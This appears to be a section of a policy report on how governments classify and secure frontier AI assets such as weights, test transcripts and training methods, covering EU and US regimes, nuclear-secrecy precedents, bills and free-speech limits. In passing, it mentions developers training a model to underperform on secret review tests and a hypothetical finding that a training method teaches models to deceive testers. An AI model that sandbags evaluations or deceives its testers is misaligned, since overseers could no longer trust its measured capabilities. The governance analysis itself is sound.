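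Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

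The category mainly serves public safety, but it also protects fundamental rights and helps the European market run smoothly. It has little to do with keeping European companies ahead, since European, American and Chinese developers face the same duties if they offer such a model in the EU. Unlike the American framework, it also applies to open-weight models.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies openness as the main difference between the European and American systems. Both let a government examine a model, but Europe does so under a published law, while nobody outside the American process can see its criteria. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the European Commission's AI Office access because it is also their regulator. Europe's use of computing power to measure danger is also crude, since a small model trained on virus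 data could be more hazardous than a much larger general one.

### What the categories leave out

All four measures apply to models, and three mainly concern models that a firm sells or plans to release. The measures largely leave out several assets that a firm itself ranks as important.

- **Helpful-only models** get no category of their own. The 2025 rule makes no distinction between a model with safeguards and one without, so it would cover the weights of both above the threshold, but nobody enforces it. The executive order's 30 days of access precede a release, and a firm normally never releases a helpful-only model.
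- **Test results** have no required level of protection. The government's benchmark is classified, but a developer's own transcripts of a model attacking a network aren't classified just because they reveal similar things. European officials can demand test results, which is different from telling a firm how to store them.
- **Algorithmic insights** fall outside all four. A researcher could describe a new training method to someone abroad without exporting any weights.
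- **Retired weights** have little protection under American rules. The executive order looks ahead to new releases, and the export rule would drop old models as open ones overtook them. In Europe, the duty can continue.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the security measures.

The gap for insights is the most surprising, because a rival state with plenty of chips might gain more from a stolen method than from stolen weights. American criminal law punishes the theft of such methods as trade secrets, but prosecution comes after the leak. Governments may have started with models because models are easier to define than insights. An official can count the operations used in training or test what a model does, but would struggle to write a threshold for an idea. Licensing ideas would also restrict ordinary scientific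 conversation, including about safety research.

### Classifying against a secret threshold

A firm can't tell from public documents whether its model is a covered frontier model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the threshold is classified and the government will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework included or who the trusted partners were. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

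The government has decent reasons to keep the test secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid a review. The questions might also show adversaries which attacks worry the government most. These reasons are weaker for keeping the threshold secret, because knowing roughly how capable a covered model is wouldn't reveal the questions. They are weaker still for the framework's procedures, such as how long a review takes and whether a company can appeal.

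Tech Policy Press suggests combining a classified test with a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The screen would flag some models that the classified test later cleared, but a start-up could use it to plan its launch.

As hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the only sure way for a firm to learn its status for now is to ask the government. This makes a voluntary scheme less voluntary, because a firm that never asks risks discovering its status after launch, as Anthropic did in a different way with Fable 5. Asking is also easier for a large company with a team in Washington and staff with security clearances.

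A firm that doesn't want to ask officials yet can compare its model's cyber test scores with published results for models that have already drawn government intervention, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If its model does about as well, it should plan for a delay of at least 30 days and warn its customers. The comparison gives only a guess, since officials can change a secret threshold without telling anyone.

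The firm shouldn't rank hazards by the government's answer, because the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon.

### The argument over the American measures

The administration's basic defence is that the framework is voluntary and that the order forbids a licensing system. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the government has no duty to publicise something just because it isn't classified. On the export directive, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick wrote in a letter of June 26 that the department had examined the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and was satisfied with the safeguards for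 Mythos 5.

Supporters could add that the directive worked quickly. Within 18 days Anthropic had a better classifier and had promised closer cooperation, whereas a new law might have taken years. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but accepts that the models' known abilities give some factual support to the fear of foreign military use.

Critics think the voluntary scheme and the directive together amount to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that no developer will feel free to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It worries that a president could secretly favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The Center is especially suspicious because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. But it accepts that the government may sometimes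 need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have done the same with Mythos.

Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a compulsory licence through the order alone, because that would need a law passed by Congress or an existing power that the order doesn't cite. Members of Congress also questioned the new use of export controls in a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

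Others object that the measures may damage the national advantage they are meant to protect. RANE warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. RUSI argues that foreign governments have now seen that they could lose access to an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or use Chinese open-weight ones. It is too early to know how many will. Building a frontier model is extremely expensive, and some customers may accept occasional interruptions in order to use the best model.

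The critics have a stronger case on procedure than on the original decision. People outside the government can't judge whether suspending Fable 5 was reasonable without knowing what officials knew on June 12. Anthropic, which lost the use of its best models for more than two weeks, still wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, open and based on technical facts.

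The tests for a firm's secrecy can also help judge a government's. Officials who kept the framework private only to protect security should be willing to show it in confidence to the congressional committees that oversee them. Several senators have written to ask for details. If the administration refused even a closed briefing, it would seem more likely to be keeping the framework secret to preserve its discretion than to protect security.

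## Proposals for a government tier that overrides the firm's

The categories that governments have imposed on AI models still let developers decide how to protect most of their assets. Several proposals would add a government tier, meaning a minimum level of protection that officials set for an asset. American law already does something similar with nuclear secrets, inventions and the security plans of dangerous factories.

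### How American law already binds private information

| Regime | Who classifies | Does it cover what a firm created itself? | What happens to the commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act | Congress set the subjects, and the Energy Department decides what to release | Yes, from the moment of creation | The firm can share it only with cleared people, and can't patent an invention useful only in nuclear weapons |
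| Secrecy orders on patents | The patent office, when a defence or other agency objects to publication | Yes, if the firm applies for a patent | No patent while the order lasts, but the firm can claim compensation |
| Nuclear Safeguards Information | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the rules and plant operators apply them | Yes, if it describes a plant's security | Hardly any effect |
| Chemical facility rules (lapsed in 2023) | The Department of Homeland Security | Yes, if it describes a plant's weaknesses or security plans | Hardly any effect |
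| Classified contracts | The agency that awards the contract | Usually only what the firm produces for the government | The government pays, but the firm can sell the secret parts only to approved buyers |

Restricted Data covers how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, how to produce the material for them and how to generate energy with it. Anything on these subjects is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, unless the Energy Department has released it. In 2001 the department applied the rule to the Australian company Silex's privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex could still license its method, but only people with security clearances could work on the secret parts.

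The government issues patent secrecy orders case by case. An order lasts a year, and the agency that requested it can ask for renewals indefinitely. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The system doesn't reach inventors who never apply for a patent, so it would miss most AI training methods, which firms keep as trade secrets.

The nuclear and chemical security rules protect descriptions of a company's defences. A nuclear plant's operator can't publish where its guards stand, but this doesn't reduce its electricity sales. The AI equivalent would be a map of the servers that hold the weights, or an inspector's list of those servers' weaknesses. The chemical programme also sorted factories into four risk tiers, with stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The factories still held the same chemicals when Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023.

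Ordinary classification, which classified contracts rely on, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Weights that a firm trains with its own money for its own customers normally fall outside it, so an override would probably need a new law. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require one, though export controls and the Defense Production Act could achieve some of the same goals. Mark and Scher (2025) agree in *Governing AI R&D*. Under the "major questions doctrine", American courts expect an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance.

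### RAND's strict option and three weaker ones

Mitch and colleagues drew up four options for AI from their comparison of older American security rules. Under the strictest, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute inside the Commerce Department. The developer of a high-risk general-purpose model would register the model and do its own risk assessment, and the model's tier would then determine the security it needed. The developer would submit a security plan for approval and inspection, and the standards would include protection against state-backed thieves.

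Supervision would continue after approval. The developer would report incidents as they happened and risks every quarter, government hackers would test its defences, and the law would protect whistleblowers. A developer that didn't meet the requirements could face a corrective plan, graduated penalties, public disclosure or a suspension of its operations.

A weaker option would apply only to developers that want to sell AI to the federal government, so a developer could avoid the rules by giving up federal customers. Those developers would need authorisation at a high, medium or low level, depending on how sensitive the data was and how much damage a failure could do. Another option is an industry body that certifies its members and can withdraw the certificate. The weakest option has no compulsory standards, but the government would share threat intelligence and give developers access to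 its programmes for testing defences and vetting staff.

Mitch and colleagues rate the strict option highest for security and likely compliance, and worst for the burden on industry, based on judgement rather than measurement. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI could become and how far market incentives already deal with the danger. Nevo argues that those incentives fail when, for example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a company's systems for use in a war, because the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

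At least one developer, OpenAI, accepts the principle and has asked governments to require AI developers, and companies that run models for others, to secure the systems they control.

### What Congress has considered

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) write an "AI Security Playbook". The director would decide which AI systems, such as those that match human experts at cyberattacks, would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. The playbook would identify what a thief could use to build similar systems. The bill's definition of theft covers models, weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights". It includes taking them by exploiting a public interface, so it could cover some distillation.

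The playbook would also identify any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. But the bill states that the part about government involvement doesn't authorise any regulation, so it would provide advice without overriding a firm's own tier.

FedScoop reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, but as of January 2026 the bill had not become law. In December 2025, Congress passed a narrower measure, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), as part of the annual defence bill. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been in these bills.

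Section 6601 directs the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, and to identify weaknesses that could allow sabotage. Companies may choose to help. The section doesn't name weights or algorithmic insights, and it includes nothing like the playbook's questions about government involvement. A firm that reads the guidance, or the part it has clearance to read, can still keep its own tiers.

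Other bills would check a firm's work without replacing its classification. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require each very large developer to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the developer's safety framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm.

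A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a set level of computing power to let the Energy Department test their models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would have Congress's audit office examine the security around model weights.

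### Calls for state secrecy

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025), an essay on the defence site War on the Rocks, proposes the clearest override. Arnold is a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but thinks AI developers now resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies.

Arnold's lowest tier would leave models almost unregulated. In the middle tier, developers would have to disclose more about their models and test them for safety, while the state would enforce secrecy for weights, novel algorithms and architectures. In the top tier, models and the methods for building them would become state secrets. The government would audit the data centres, and staff would need security clearances. A task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials would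 set the thresholds, based on model abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on the legal site Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that protecting AI laboratories is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That principle doesn't settle which assets officials should control, because a laboratory's security covers everything from model weights to sales forecasts.

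*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a narrower role for officials. Government agencies would set hazard levels for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and require safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, and check the safeguards while the companies built their models.

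| Proposal | What it would cover | Who would set the level |
|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues' strict option | High-risk general-purpose models and their developers' security | A new federal institute |
| Readiness Act | Models, weights, architectures and core insights, but only with advice | The director of the NSA |
| Arnold's middle tier | Weights, novel algorithms and architectures | A government task force |
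| Arnold's top tier | Models and all the methods for building them | The same task force |
| Feldman and colleagues | The security of the whole laboratory | The federal government |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | The most advanced models and their safeguards | Federal agencies and national laboratories |

The case for the broader proposals depends heavily on national advantage. Arnold fears that China will develop human-level AI first, perhaps by stealing American work. Someone with that fear would care a great deal about a method that makes training cheaper, even if it never helped anyone make a weapon.

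Neither Arnold's list nor the Readiness Act includes transcripts of hazardous tests, so a firm that protected only the assets they list could leave a file of expert-checked answers about viruses on an ordinary shared drive.

### One design and three assets

Congress could adopt a version of the strict option that classifies assets instead of companies. A developer would have to register every asset to which it had given its highest hazard label, and anything in categories that officials had published, including hazardous transcripts. Officials would put an asset in the government tier if a leak would substantially increase the risk of severe harm beyond what open models already made possible. The firm would then have to protect it at roughly SL4, the level meant to keep out leading state-backed groups. Officials could not consider the asset's commercial value or its usefulness to national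 industry.

**The business plan** would stay under the firm's control. It has no hazard label, so the firm wouldn't have to register it. *A Safety and Security Framework* similarly limits federal examiners to national security and excludes business decisions. One page of the plan might still belong in the government tier if, for instance, it explained how to get into the room that holds the weights. The firm could move that page to a separate file and leave the rest where the sales staff can read it. If the plan called for selling dangerous weights to a careless buyer, officials could block the transfer without classifying the plan.

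An override would matter most for **superseded weights**. Suppose a developer retires a model at month 12, but no open model matches its help with virology until month 30. The firm wants to move the weights to cheaper storage as soon as sales end. Officials compare the model with the best open ones on each dangerous ability, find that it is ahead in virology, and put its weights in the government tier for a year. They renew the order at month 24. Once an open model catches up at month 30, the order is no longer needed, but it would run until month 36 unless the firm could ask for an early review.

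The firm could also delete every copy of the weights, since the order would require it to protect them but not to keep them. If the firm went bankrupt, the tier would have to continue to apply to the weights under any buyer.

A broad training method is the disputed case. Suppose the developer finds a way to train any language model with a third of the usual computing power. The method has no special connection with weapons, but a leak could give a rival its next models, including their dangerous abilities, several months sooner.

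People who want the government to control such methods can point to nuclear history. Mark and Scher recount how physicists began withholding papers in 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them to build a bomb. One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

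That example also shows how much secrecy can depend on luck, since it would have achieved little if the German measurement had been right. Several AI developers now have the staff and computers to find the same method, so a secret may last only months. A government tier for every algorithmic insight, as RAND defines the term, would also cover much of a research team's work.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt AI development, yet they still list how to promote security for algorithmic secrets as an open research question. The design could leave a broad method outside the government tier but require basic security for as long as the firm keeps it secret. The firm could choose to publish the method, and officials who wanted to stop publication would have to go to court. A method that makes free models much better at helping with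 a biological attack would go into the tier.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to stop people from publishing. That limit matters much more when a company wants to post its weights for anyone to download, or a researcher wants to describe a method at a conference, than when an order only covers how a firm stores something it already wants to keep secret. Storage rules have little to do with the First Amendment because they don't stop anyone from speaking.

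Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They discuss Daniel Bernstein's challenge to a rule requiring a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the software was speech. Mark and Scher read the appeals court as excluding object code, the version meant for machines, but note that the case isn't binding precedent.

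An article in Lawfare takes the other side, arguing that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", though it accepts that this is contestable. If a court agreed, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that it had a compelling reason for a restriction and had kept it as narrow as possible.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases a related argument on model outputs, saying that people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and that firms make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion on the best Beatle may be one that nobody at the company holds, so it is hard to see as a message from one person to another. But the article doesn't claim that weights and outputs have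 no constitutional protection.

Courts may take years to settle whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, regardless of how they rule. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

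The government faces a higher legal barrier to imposing secrecy on research methods. Mark and Scher call a ban on publishing AI research a classic prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The broad training method would probably fail that test. Any harm from publication would be irreparable, but the threat would be neither very direct nor immediate, because someone would still have to spend months training a model and someone else would have to misuse it. A recipe that lets anyone turn a free model into a capable assistant for making a known virus comes much closer to passing.

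Courts haven't decisively tested nuclear secrecy either. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that autumn after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional. An AI law that relied on the nuclear one as a precedent would be open to the same uncertainty.

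Licensing the release of models has better prospects. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which the government can justify more easily if it follows a fair procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. An AI licensing law could include all three safeguards. The judge would need expert help to decide in a week or two whether a model was dangerous.

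### Officials, small firms and outside researchers

Officials who assign tiers would have the same reasons to over-classify as those who handle government secrets. The "born secret" approach makes this worse because nobody has to decide that a particular document is dangerous. An AI law could instead require a written decision for each asset. It could also borrow from the law on nuclear Safeguards Information, which requires the regulator to apply the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. These measures would give a firm something specific to dispute, though they wouldn't change officials' incentives.

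Mitch and colleagues accept that strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. To illustrate with invented figures, a security programme costing $20 million a year would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 200% for a start-up that earns $10 million.

The usual way to reduce the burden on small firms is to scale duties to company size. That works for paperwork but not for securing dangerous assets, because losing a model trained on virus data is just as dangerous if only ten people built it. The government could store such a model for a start-up and let the start-up's staff work on it there. Arnold's idea of treating security as a joint investment by government and industry would also help, though it could become a subsidy for the largest companies. A tier limited to the most hazardous assets would not affect most small firms.

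Officials could also use an override to punish companies the government dislikes. The Center for American Progress points to President Trump's "history of corruption and retaliation against enemies". An official could put a critic's new model in the top tier while approving a friend's similar model. Federal examiners inside a company would have even more chances to help or hurt it, and those hoping to work for a competitor later might have a reason to hurt it.

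Supporters of an override can reply that the danger already exists, because the June directive took two models offline without any new law. A statute with public criteria could reduce officials' discretion. But it would also give a hostile government a permanent office, a staff and a list of every developer's most dangerous assets. The statute's benefit would depend largely on whether courts could review individual decisions quickly.

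Outside safety researchers could lose the most from secrecy. If a university team found that a popular training method taught models to deceive their testers, Arnold's top tier might make part of the finding a state secret, because explaining it would require describing the method. Foreign members of the team might be unable to get clearances. Mark and Scher note that courts broadly accept First Amendment protection for academic research, which would make such a restriction hard to defend. But that protection wouldn't give the team access to a company's secret weights.

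Nuclear law partly addresses this problem with access permits, which let qualified outsiders use some Restricted Data. A similar permit for AI could let vetted researchers study a government-tier model at the company or at a national laboratory, with a deadline for deciding each application. This would still be slower than downloading a model and testing it the same day.

### Safeguards for an override

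**Published criteria** would tell a firm in advance what to register. *A Safety and Security Framework* calls for the government to publish its hazard levels within six months, along with a plan for implementing them. The exact questions in a test for weapons knowledge could stay secret, as long as the public knows which abilities count, how much more help than an open model gives is too much, and who decides. The same test would have to apply to every developer.

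Published criteria also make it easier to respond proportionately. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government needs something between inaction and a shutdown like the 18-day one in June. For a badly protected retired model, officials could first require the firm to disconnect the server or move the weights to a safer site, and penalize it only if it refuses.

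**Expiry dates** should force officials to check that the hazard still exists. Patent secrecy orders show how this can go wrong. Agencies typically add only a hundred or so new orders a year, so most of the roughly 6,000 in force are renewals. An AI order could end after a year unless officials produced a fresh comparison with the best open models. Some transcripts might stay dangerous for decades, and officials would have to renew those orders many times, but the extra work is worth it to find the orders that are no longer needed.

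An appeal should go to someone outside the agency that made the decision. An inventor under a patent secrecy order can appeal to the commerce secretary, who belongs to the same administration as the agency that requested the order. An appeal to a panel with its own technical staff, and then to a judge who could see secret evidence under seal, would be more independent. A leak can't be undone, so the asset should stay in the higher tier during the appeal, and the panel would therefore need a short deadline. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure whenever the government restricts or pauses a model's deployment. A similar procedure could cover an order to keep weights secret.

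**Compensation** would cover lawful uses that the order prevents, such as licensing a retired model to another company. The patent and nuclear laws both let inventors seek payment. An AI firm would probably still have to pay for its own ordinary security, as a factory pays for its fire doors. Since trade secrets can count as property, a court might order payment even if the law offered none.

The cost would vary widely between assets. To use invented figures, a ban on licensing the superseded weights might cost the firm $3 million, while a ban on using or licensing the training method might cost it $500 million. The override would be cheapest for a dangerous asset that no longer sells. If the agency had to compensate the firm from its own budget, officials would think harder before restricting a valuable method, but they might also hesitate to restrict a dangerous one. Congress could set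 aside a separate fund for the largest claims and make the agency pay a fixed share of each.
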